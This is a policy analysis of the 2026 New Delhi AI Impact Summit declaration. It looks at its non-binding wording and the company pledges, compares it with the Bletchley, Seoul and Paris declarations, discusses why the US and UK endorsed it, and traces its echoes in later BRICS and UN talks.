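The EU has detailed rules for approving non-binding texts because two of its institutions went to court over one. In 2013 the European Commission decided to sign an addendum about Croatia to a memorandum on Swiss financial contributions without first getting the Council's approval. The Commission argued that it needed no approval if a text matched existing EU policy. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the decision in 2016, according to the Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), a note from the Council's lawyers.

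The Court held that signing a non-binding text is always an act of policy-making. The Council therefore has to give approval twice, once before the talks begin and again before anyone signs. The second approval is necessary even if the negotiators got exactly what the Council asked for, because the EU's interests may have changed in the meantime. Officials later agreed on an administrative routine for handling these texts, according to the Council of the EU's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017).

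The declaration went through both steps. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) for the meetings of 28 January and 2 February lists it under "Authorisation to negotiate a non-binding instrument". The Council's *Summary Record* (2026) for 18 to 23 February lists it under "Approval of a non-binding instrument". The member states' deputy ambassadors passed it without discussion each time.

The International Coffee Agreement 2022, a treaty on the February agenda, required one Council decision on signing it, another on concluding it, and the consent of the European Parliament. The Parliament had no vote on the AI declaration, which is not a treaty.

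A text can still change under the lighter procedure. The EU used it for the Paris statement in 2025, and the member states' officials discussed drafts at three meetings that January, which suggests their governments thought the wording mattered. The Commission's final version reflected their written comments, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

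### How strong are the verbs?

The law imposes nothing, so any obligation has to come from the declaration's wording. The table ranks the main verbs in the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs from weakest to strongest. The order is partly a matter of judgement, especially in the middle.

| Wording | Times used | What it refers to | What the endorsers accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "take note of" | 6 | Projects in every pillar except security | The project exists |
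| "acknowledge" | 1 | The summit's contribution to cooperation | A favourable view of the summit |
| "recognize" | 6 | Mostly the importance of access, security and collaboration | Something is true or important |
| "encouraging" | 1 | International work on reskilling | Such work is welcome |
| "underscore" | 1 | Energy-efficient AI | It is especially important |
| "look forward to" | 1 | Cooperation that leads to "concrete actions" | They hope to see it |
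| "remain committed to" | 1 | "Advancing our shared aspirations" | They will keep pursuing general aims |
| "will work to" | 1 | "Foster shared understanding" | They will keep talking |

The endorsers write about their own future conduct only in the last three phrases. The firmest is "We will work to", but they promise to work on a shared understanding of "how AI could be made to serve humanity", "while respecting national sovereignty", so a government could break this promise only by refusing to discuss AI at all.

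"Remain committed to" is also weak, because the declaration applies it to "aspirations" rather than a specific amount, such as 10,000 chips for researchers in poorer countries. The conclusion refers to future "concrete actions", but the endorsers don't name any.

The declaration uses "recognize" for statements of varying strength. In the science pillar, the endorsers recognise only that better research infrastructure can help scientists use AI. The strongest use is in the energy pillar, where they recognise principles that "would guide us", though even there they chose "would" over "will". The text uses "would" five times and never uses "shall", "must" or "agree".

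The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Eight uses describe the projects and documents in the pillars, one describes the companies' security measures, and one describes the guidelines and principles in the conclusion. The two playbooks are the only named documents without the label, but they hardly need it, since a reference book doesn't require anyone to do anything.

Some press coverage made the declaration sound firmer than it is. Under the heading "Commitments secured", The National reported that participants had committed to advancing shared priorities in AI governance. In the declaration, they only acknowledge that the summit "will contribute to" cooperation on shared priorities, and the word "governance" doesn't appear.

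### No targets or deadlines

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration had no concrete commitments. The text supports this, as it sets no numerical targets. The endorsers want more affordable AI resources, more training and more efficient AI, but they don't specify a price, a number of people to train or an amount of energy to save.

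The declaration also has no budget and doesn't require endorsers to report on anything. It sets no date for a review and doesn't mention the next summit in Switzerland. It assigns no tasks to individual countries such as France or Kenya, so it couldn't be used at that summit to judge whether they had done their part.

The endorsers could have included one binding duty without writing a treaty on AI. Santalova cites the Jeddah Amendment, part of a regional code of conduct against piracy, which is expressly non-binding except for one provision on consultations. A similar exception in New Delhi might have required each endorser to publish a page a year on what it had contributed to one of the projects. That would have taken very little work and required no change to national laws. But India might have lost some endorsers, since many governments dislike even small reporting duties.

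### What did the companies promise?

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the two pledges that 13 AI developers made at the summit, are more specific than the declaration. Besides Sarvam, the Indian participants include BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

The statistics promised in the first pledge cover how people use AI, information that only the companies have. Governments could use them to study AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. A labour ministry might learn, for instance, that accountants in its country mostly use AI to check their work, while translators use it to do whole jobs.

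The second pledge is about testing in neglected languages and cultures. Developers have tested models far more thoroughly in English than in most other languages, so a model that gives sound medical advice in English may make mistakes in Amharic that nobody has looked for. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call this pledge a clear requirement, "albeit nonbinding", and the first of its kind, and they credit years of research and advocacy for it.

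Unlike the declaration, the first pledge has a deadline. The companies are to publish their findings by the next AI summit, according to *The Big Picture*, a review of the New Delhi meeting by the consultancy The Asia Group. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a set of questions about risk management that developers answer publicly. The OECD runs the framework, which grew out of a G7 initiative.

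The deadline is the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, so no company has missed it yet. In 2025, before making the pledge, OpenAI and Anthropic both published studies of how people use their chatbots. The pledge will have achieved more if companies that had never released such data do so by the summit.

The results may be hard to compare because the companies keep "flexibility in choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. One company could count users while another counts conversations. Nobody outside the companies has to approve the tests, so a developer could technically fulfil the second pledge by testing its model in twenty languages with easy questions.

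### The case for binding rules

Amnesty International argued bluntly against voluntary texts on the day the summit ended. In its *Global/India* (2026), senior director Erika Guevara Rosas calls the AI summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protection for human rights. She wants governments to ban technologies incompatible with those rights and give the public a real part in decisions about AI.

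The argument rests partly on cases from India, the host country. In 2024 Amnesty documented how an automated government system in the state of Telangana had excluded thousands of people from social protection, including help with food, income and housing. It had investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad, the state's capital, in 2021. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty warned that voluntary pledges and industry standards are no substitute for enforceable regulation that can prevent such violations and give people a remedy.

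A family in Telangana that has lost its food ration to a software error needs an official who is legally required to hear its appeal, and the declaration doesn't provide one. JURIST reports that a coalition of digital rights groups asked for transparency obligations and independent oversight, which might have made such errors easier to find. Neither "transparency" nor "oversight" appears in the declaration. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the summit "promises little more than spectacle".

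These arguments are persuasive about what the declaration lacks, but it is less clear that the declaration does any damage. India could already give the family a right of appeal without an international text, and a treaty might not help the family until India changed its own law.

Amnesty's deeper worry is that summits let governments and companies look responsible while they put off regulation. This is hard to prove, because nobody knows what laws governments would have passed without the summits. But the worry is reasonable when a government prefers voluntary pledges on principle, as India's appears to.

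### The case for voluntary texts

The declaration is non-binding, but Das and Grover (2026), writing in the Indian business newspaper Mint, expect it to shape global collaboration on AI. They report that India's central government considers voluntary pledges more effective.

The best argument for this view is the list of endorsers. The United States would almost certainly have refused to sign a treaty, given Kratsios's speech against global governance of AI, and China and Russia might have refused too. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, adopted a binding treaty on AI in May 2024. Eleven countries from outside the organisation took part, including the United States and Japan, but India, China and Russia did not.

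Ninety countries could agree on the declaration largely because it required little of them. Such broad agreement is valuable only if it leads to results.

A second advantage is that countries can choose which subjects to support, as Nigeria did when it backed the Trusted AI Commons but not the declaration. Under a single treaty on all seven pillars, a serious objection to one pillar could have kept a country out of the other six.

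Voluntary texts also suit countries with few specialists. If a treaty required every member to audit its government's AI systems, a small state with nobody able to do an audit would be in breach from the first day. The same state can use a free playbook as soon as it is published, though it may need help applying the advice.

Seven weeks before the summit, MP-IDSA argued for "accountable voluntary mechanisms", which countries could choose whether to join, but which would require those that joined to show what they had done. The declaration is voluntary but has no such requirement. Adding one would answer part of Amnesty's criticism without driving away governments that reject binding rules.

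### Did earlier promises lead to anything?

India obtained another non-binding promise on AI in September 2023, when it hosted the G20 summit. The G20 leaders wrote that they would "work together to promote international cooperation" and further discussions on the international governance of AI. That wording is about as strong as the AI Impact declaration's "we will work to foster shared understanding".

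The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether G20 members do what they promised. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. Its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* gives an average of +0.69, or 85%, for nine promises from that summit. On AI, all nineteen countries and the EU scored +1.

The scoring rules explain much of this success. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave full marks to any member that took some action to promote cooperation and some action to further talks on governance. One action could count for both, and even a verbal reaffirmation could count towards cooperation. Argentina's record includes a seminar on web accessibility, a regional conference on AI and a UN resolution. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so every other G20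 country could claim credit for it too.

The score shows that governments kept talking about AI for a year, but not that the promise caused this. Britain, for example, had announced the Bletchley summit three months before the G20 leaders met. Under the same scoring rules, most of the declaration's endorsers could get a perfect score for its preamble with one or two conferences.

The record from Bletchley and Seoul is better where someone took responsibility for a specific task and had money for it, even without a treaty. At Bletchley, governments backed a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Britain also set up and funded an institute to test AI models, and other countries followed.

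In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, nine months later. The frameworks were to explain how each company would judge whether a model was too dangerous to develop or release. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists three outcomes the companies were supposed to achieve. Most of the companies had published a framework by the Paris summit. Outsiders could tell which ones had because the companies had promised a specific document by a specific date.

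Companies have loosened their frameworks after publishing them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The following month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by one of its security standards. Neither change clearly broke the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds. The New Delhi pledges give companies similar discretion, since each company can choose the measures of AI use and the language tests it uses to fulfil them.

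## How does it differ from earlier summit declarations, and why did the United States sign?

Like the declarations from earlier AI summits, the New Delhi Declaration is not binding, and it differs from them mainly in subject. Governments wrote mostly about the dangers of AI at Bletchley Park in 2023, but almost entirely about its benefits in New Delhi. This change helps explain why the United States endorsed the declaration after refusing to endorse the Paris statement.

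### The four texts compared

The UK government published the Bletchley text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the three texts from Seoul: a short declaration by leaders, a statement of intent on safety science and a longer statement by ministers. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with a list of its endorsers.

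| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in 2024) | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD |
| Main subject | Safety of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | AI in the public interest, access and sustainability | Spreading the benefits of AI |
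| Severe risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | None; the only risk named is to "information integrity" | None |
| Testing | Developers of frontier AI should test it for safety | Outside evaluations and shared guidelines for safety testing | "Audit" is one of a new platform's fields of work | Tools and benchmarks in the Trusted AI Commons |
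| Human rights | Governments should protect them | Governments should protect and promote them | AI should be "human rights based" | Not mentioned |
| Regulation | "Pro-innovation and proportionate", taking risks into account | Frameworks based on risk, including for frontier AI | "Policy standards, in line with international frameworks" | "Appropriate policy frameworks" |
| International governance | Cooperation through existing forums | National frameworks that fit together; cooperation at the UN, G7, G20 and OECD | "Coordination in international governance"; a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Not mentioned |
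| Follow-up bodies | Support for a research network on frontier AI safety | A planned network for the science of AI safety | A public interest AI platform; observatories for energy and jobs | Two commons, a science network and a social empowerment platform |

The Seoul ministerial statement was the most specific about danger. Ministers planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds or weapons. It commends the first two summits for their work on safety but is mostly about access, jobs and energy. Most of the shift away from severe risks therefore happened at Paris, a year before New Delhi.

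Counts of the Paris endorsers vary. The French presidency's version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), has 57 countries because it omits Cambodia and lists Estonia twice. It also lists the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, a European consumer organisation and the AI company Hugging Face. The New Delhi list has no companies or campaign groups, and IFAD is its only UN body.

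Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Djibouti and the African Union Commission endorsed the Paris statement but are not on the New Delhi list. The New Delhi declaration has far more endorsers overall, but the summit series lost some African support when it moved to the Global South.

### A search for the missing words

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "human rights", "regulation" or "governance". The copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has no related forms such as "safe", "risks" or "regulatory". "Secure" and "security" appear twice each, all in the third pillar and its heading.

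The table shows how many times each word appears in the four declarations, excluding titles and lists of countries. For Seoul, it covers only the leaders' declaration. The count for "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based".

| Word | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Risk | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Human rights | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Regulation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
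| Governance | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The New Delhi Declaration differs most from the three earlier declarations in its use of the terms "human rights" and "governance", which appeared in all three and were still common in Paris. The use of "safety" and "risk" had been declining since Bletchley. The absence of "regulation" means little, since governments had barely used the word at any of the summits.

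Other phrases in the declaration cover some of the missing terms. "Policy frameworks" can include regulation, and "international cooperation" covers some of what people mean by governance. But the declaration has no substitute for "human rights", and its nearest equivalent to "risk" is much weaker. The governments at Bletchley affirmed that deepening their understanding of AI's potential risks "and of actions to address them is especially urgent", while the endorsers in New Delhi noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

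The two sentences are so similar that a drafter may well have started from the Bletchley text, though diplomats routinely reuse such phrases. The later version refers to "aspects" instead of risks, describes the work as important instead of urgent, and omits the reference to action.

The New Delhi declaration also names no other international body or agreement on AI, referring only to "existing international and other initiatives". The Paris statement had acknowledged work by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20.

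### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

The American government never gave an official reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance came closest in his speech at the summit. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and wanted governments to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The speech explains the Trump administration's objections to European law well, but it does little to explain its objections to the Paris statement, which doesn't contain the word "regulation".

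An unnamed official who was present for the talks, and whose country had endorsed the statement, gave the Financial Times a more specific explanation. The official said language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to Unique Tokens' copy of the newspaper's report, *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The statement's priorities included "reinforcing international cooperation to promote coordination in international governance". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* adds that the United States reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity and diversity.

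These accounts are second-hand, and the official worked for another government, but they fit what the administration did next. American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance of AI by the time of the Paris summit, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. CSIS saw a sharper break in the American statement at the UN Security Council later in 2025.

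Britain did give reasons, and they were nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the Paris statement but that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance". The government also thought it had not dealt properly with national security. A footnote in the Élysée's version limits the statement to civil uses of AI, which would have made some national security questions hard to include.

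Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was unconvinced, and told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with. The Financial Times quoted someone close to the government who suggested the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that it was too vague. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States.

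### What American officials said in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, addressed the New Delhi summit on 20 February, the day before India released the declaration. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and warned countries against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The American news site Common Dreams concluded that the United States would "apparently" not endorse the declaration.

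The United States signed the declaration without publicly explaining why, so every account of its reasons is an inference. Kratsios's speech does not mention the declaration, and neither does the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a summary of what the delegation said and announced.

The declaration's wording is a good explanation for why the United States signed. Most of the language that reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris is absent, including "governance", "multilateral", "inclusive", "diversity" and any reference to the UN. The Americans had also disagreed with the Paris language on international collaboration, according to the Indian news site The Wire, which cites the Financial Times. The New Delhi declaration still calls for "further international cooperation", though it doesn't link this to governance. It also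 omits the words "climate" and "equity", which Kratsios called "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" in his speech. The preamble's promise to respect national sovereignty is close to Kratsios's argument that AI governance "must be local".

The declaration matches Kratsios's remarks more closely on trust. He said people would trust AI only if there were "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest". The declaration's paragraph on building trust also calls for "policy frameworks" that promote "the public interest". The trade publication MeriTalk noticed the declaration's general resemblance to the administration's positions.

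The resemblance doesn't prove that the Americans wrote the passage. Negotiators had settled the wording by 10 February, so Kratsios's staff could equally have borrowed from the declaration, and "the public interest" is a common phrase. But the delegation probably knew the text well by the time he spoke, and saw no conflict between it and his speech. There is little conflict, because Kratsios objected to "bureaucracies and centralized control" and the declaration sets up neither.

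His remark about symbolic efforts is more awkward, because the declaration is about as symbolic as an international text can be.

### The agreements between the United States and India

The United States also had other business in New Delhi, where India joined Pax Silica on the day of Kratsios's speech. The US-led group works to secure AI supply chains, and its members cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and data centres. Seven countries founded it in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026)).

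The two governments also issued a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". According to the text in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), they want to move beyond "the paralysis of fear" and take an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". They see failing to lead on AI, rather than AI's progress, as a significant risk to the free world.

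The partnership has three priorities:

- On regulation, both governments "pledge to adopt and mainstream" rules that encourage innovation and investment.
- On infrastructure, they plan to work together on energy, critical minerals, semiconductors and skilled workers.
- On business, they want more investment across borders, new data centres and better access to processors.

The joint statement uses the verb "pledge", which is stronger than any verb in the New Delhi declaration. It also uses "risk" and "regulation", so both governments were willing to use those words when they could decide between themselves what the words referred to.

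Officials explained the agreements more freely than they explained the declaration. India's foreign ministry called the agreements a milestone in relations with the United States and spoke of resilient supply chains and "trusted compute", according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, called them a rejection of "weaponised dependency".

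Analysts were more willing to name China. ISAS (2026), a South Asian studies institute in Singapore, wrote that the agreements help build technology networks that depend less on China. It judged that Washington gains a large market and pool of engineers, while India gets access to more advanced AI. *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026), an Associated Press report, linked India's entry to a wider improvement in relations after disputes over trade and energy.

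The declaration was already so easy for the United States to accept that it may not have needed a deal to sign it. None of these accounts reports that it endorsed the text in return for India joining Pax Silica, though the timing fits and refusing to endorse the host's main text would have spoiled the occasion.

The United States also had a commercial interest in the declaration. In his speech, Kratsios promoted the American AI Exports Program, which offers other countries American chips, cloud services and models. He announced new sources of finance for poorer buyers and a corps of volunteers to help them use the technology. A declaration that encourages every country to adopt AI is good publicity for such a programme, even though it favours no particular supplier.

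Washington has since put more effort into these agreements. In June 2026, 35 countries and regions signed a broader version of the joint statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, at the second Pax Silica summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Pax Silica itself had 25 members by August. As in New Delhi, the text for more governments had milder wording. The broader statement drops "the paralysis of fear", "unapologetically" and "the free world", and adds workers, citizens and communities to the people that regulation should empower.

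### Britain and China

Britain's endorsement is harder to explain than America's. If Britain refused to endorse the Paris statement for being unclear about global governance and weak on national security, it should have liked the New Delhi declaration even less, since that text has nothing on governance and only a few general phrases on security. The main accounts of the summit include no official British explanation for the change.

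The objections stated in Paris may not have been decisive, or British priorities may have changed. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, as Tejas Bharadwaj recounts in the collection by Singh and colleagues. The United States replaced its own safety institute with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by 2026 both governments preferred the word "security".

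China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations but is on neither of the Seoul lists. In Paris, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said China wanted to work with other countries on AI security and spoke of "a community with a shared future for mankind", according to the news site PYMNTS. There is no comparable statement on record of China's reasons for endorsing the New Delhi text. China accepted both "catastrophic harm" at Bletchley and "security aspects" in New Delhi, so the exact wording on danger probably did not determine whether it endorsed a declaration.

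### What does the American endorsement show?

Amba Kak relies heavily on the US endorsement in her charge that the AI industry approves of the declaration's agenda. In an AFP report published by Khaleej Times, Kak argued that wide support, especially from a country that "held out in Paris", is a sign that the text doesn't meaningfully protect the public.

Kak is right that the American government would hardly have endorsed a text that threatened its largest technology companies, but its endorsement shows only that the industry can accept the declaration. The EU, whose AI Act American companies complain about, endorsed it too. The Paris statement was also voluntary, so it is a poor example of a text that protected the public.

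Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, Anda Bologa makes a broader version of this argument. In her view, the long list of endorsers is "by design". The declaration offers commons, playbooks and principles, and creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The lack of firm expectations explains the whole list better than industry approval does, but it can't fully explain why the United States signed, because the Paris declaration also demanded little and the United States refused to sign it.

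Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement may show some American openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. It notes that Kratsios accepted the need for some regulation at home. But the Paris statement was also non-binding, so the voluntary nature of the New Delhi text can't explain why the United States signed it after declining to sign the Paris one.

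The evidence better fits a narrower version of Brookings' reading, which is that the United States will join voluntary cooperation on AI as long as the text avoids global governance and the UN. Between Paris and New Delhi, the summit text changed more than the American position did. The United States refused to endorse the Paris declaration but endorsed the New Delhi one, even though its opposition to global governance had become more explicit.

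In Paris, Modi called for collective efforts "to establish governance and standards" that would address risks and build trust, according to The Wire. A year later, his government released a declaration that doesn't contain the words "governance", "standards" or "risk". India may have changed its mind, but it is at least as likely that it dropped the words to get more endorsers, most importantly the United States.

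Bharadwaj reads the change more favourably. He sees a shift from safety to "secure and trusted AI", in which public trust allows a society to benefit from the technology. That describes the third pillar well. He also credits India with balancing very different approaches. But he takes the British and American endorsements as a sign that governments now see public trust as central to innovation, which is a lot to conclude from support for a text that required nothing of them.

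In the same collection, Nidhi Singh writes that the declaration centres on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance". Of those adjectives, only "voluntary" appears in the declaration. Her description better fits some of the working groups' documents.

### Safety or access?

For people who work on AI safety, the omission is a loss even if the earlier texts were weak. A government that has acknowledged a risk of catastrophic harm can expect questions about what it is doing to reduce that risk, but it is much harder to hold a government to a phrase as vague as "potential security aspects".

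Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any at all. He wants countries to build on them with binding laws that stop companies from developing AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to the public.

The summit itself still addressed safety. Brookings records that Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and that several groups held sessions on evaluation and transparency. But the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention the report, although ministers in Seoul had named the interim version and noted its publication.

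The United States was also still more concerned about AI's dangers than Kratsios's speech suggests. According to The National (2026), Helberg said in June that the United States saw danger "in a practical way", as threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security, and had therefore been very careful about releasing its most advanced models. That leaves out much of what Russell worries about, but it is more specific than anything in the declaration.

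A health minister whose hospitals have no AI may reasonably worry more about being left out than about a frontier model escaping human control. Brookings attributes the new emphasis on diffusion to this fear, saying that much of the world wants to take part in AI but expects high costs, regulation or unsuitable systems to keep it out. Modi told the Paris summit that Global South countries lacked computing power, talent, data and money. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said there that the focus had to be "primarily on innovation", with regulation secondary for now.

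Singh argues that bringing AI to the people it has not yet reached is a legitimate basis for international cooperation, and shouldn't have to wait until governments have settled the questions of safety. This is a strong case for what the declaration includes but a weaker one for what it leaves out, because adding a sentence about risk would not have reduced any country's access to chips.

The Bletchley declaration had already combined warnings about AI with passages on the digital divide and on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Kenya, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines endorsed it, and their ministers also endorsed the Seoul statement on weapons and human oversight. All four later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so their wish for better access to AI had not stopped them from supporting much stronger safety language at the earlier summits.

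## Has the declaration shaped later international talks on AI?

The clearest reference to the New Delhi summit in a later international text is a congratulatory sentence from the leaders of BRICS, which India chaired in 2026. They named the summit but apparently not its declaration. There is no known citation of the declaration in the other main texts and meetings of the following months, so any case for its influence has to rest on similar wording or themes.

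Similar wording is fair evidence of borrowing when the phrase is unusual. A shared subject is much weaker evidence, because governments had been discussing access to AI and trust in it for years before February 2026. Searching for the declaration's title doesn't help much, because the BRICS text has the same name.

| Meeting, 2026 | Outcome | Who was behind it | Connection with the February summit |
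|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS foreign ministers, New Delhi, May | Chair's statement | India, as chair | Names the summit; repeats some wording and most of the themes |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | Discussion, with no agreed text reported | Open to all 193 UN members | Shared subjects |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, July | Chair's statement with 15 principles | China, as host | Shared subjects |
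| BRICS leaders, New Delhi, September | Joint declaration | The leaders of the BRICS countries | Names the summit; repeats most of the themes |
| UN General Assembly, New York, September | Calls for oversight of frontier AI, with no agreed text reported | Finland and Norway, among others | Shared subjects |

### The BRICS declaration

The BRICS leaders adopted their declaration on 12 September, according to People's Daily's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). In the long account of its AI passages in Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), the leaders congratulated India on the AI Impact Summit and expected it to strengthen international cooperation. The account includes nothing about the February declaration or its platforms.

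Much of this language goes back to 15 May, when India issued the BRICS foreign ministers' *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document* (2026). The ministers listed areas in which countries should cooperate on AI, and five of them match pillars of the February declaration:

| Ministers' wording | Pillar |
|---|---|
| "enhancing accessibility of AI resources" | Democratizing AI Resources |
| "leveraging AI for economic growth and social good" | Economic Growth and Social Good |
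| "developing trustworthy AI technologies" | Secure and Trusted AI |
| "fostering AI Science and Innovation" | Science |
| "promoting energy efficiency of AI systems" | Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency |

The ministers also acknowledged that the summit "will contribute to strengthening international cooperation". The conclusion of the February text uses almost the same words, according to the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade. The similarity is too close to be accidental, but India hosted the AI summit and chaired BRICS, so Indian officials probably drafted both passages. The repeated wording therefore doesn't necessarily show that India persuaded other governments.

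The May statement is also poor evidence of agreement, because India issued it as a chair's statement after disagreement over the war in Iran kept the ministers from producing a joint one. The September declaration is better evidence because the leaders adopted it jointly. By adopting it, South Africa, which is not on the February list, accepted most of the summit's themes.

The BRICS texts contain several words missing from the February declaration. The ministers wanted AI resources to have "safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability" and hoped to mitigate "potential risks". Webindia123 reports similar language from the leaders. India, China and Russia evidently had no objection to such words, which supports the view that negotiators left them out in February to satisfy a government outside BRICS, most likely the United States.

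BRICS leaders also committed to implementing their own Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, from their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro. That commitment is firmer than anything they wrote about the New Delhi summit, which they praised in much the same terms as the Shanghai conference.

Some of their AI passages go well beyond the seven pillars. The leaders called for intellectual property protection and fair payment to rights holders when companies train AI models. They also recognised the risk that AI will misrepresent cultures poorly represented in the training data. The foreign ministers had acknowledged in May that AI could cause "job displacement and inequality", a subject the February endorsers avoided.

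### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly had created the forum in 2025, and diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call it the first AI forum to bring together all 193 member states in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings review. But La Télé, a Swiss regional broadcaster, reported participants from more than 170 countries in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

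The Dialogue had four themes: AI's opportunities, the AI divide between countries, "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and human rights with human oversight. The General Assembly had already used the third theme's phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", in the title of a March 2024 resolution, before the February declaration referred to "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". If anyone borrowed the phrase, the New Delhi negotiators did, leaving out "safe".

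Before the session, the organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills, institutions and infrastructure they need for AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

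The ranking closely fits the New Delhi declaration. Governments endorsed a text about spreading AI's benefits, while many of the researchers and campaigners who criticised it wanted more on safety or rights. But the consultation must have begun around January, before India released the declaration, and poorer countries had asked for this kind of help at earlier summits, so the declaration probably matched what governments already wanted. Governments may still have considered safety important, even though they ranked something else first.

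Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for more than the endorsers had promised in February. He wanted guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and renewable power for every AI data centre by 2030, whereas the declaration's energy pillar sets no target or date. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth, which is closer to the declaration's wording.

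The UN's scientific panel on AI presented its first report at the session. The report found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel argued that the AI divide comes from unequal influence over how the technology develops, as well as from unequal access. This argument supports the first pillar's aim of letting every country develop AI. The panel's chairs declined to recommend any policy.

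Tanner and colleagues also summarise a meeting of experts on 23 July, held under rules that kept speakers anonymous. More than one speaker saw the Geneva session as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape global AI governance, which is how India had hoped people would see its own summit. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

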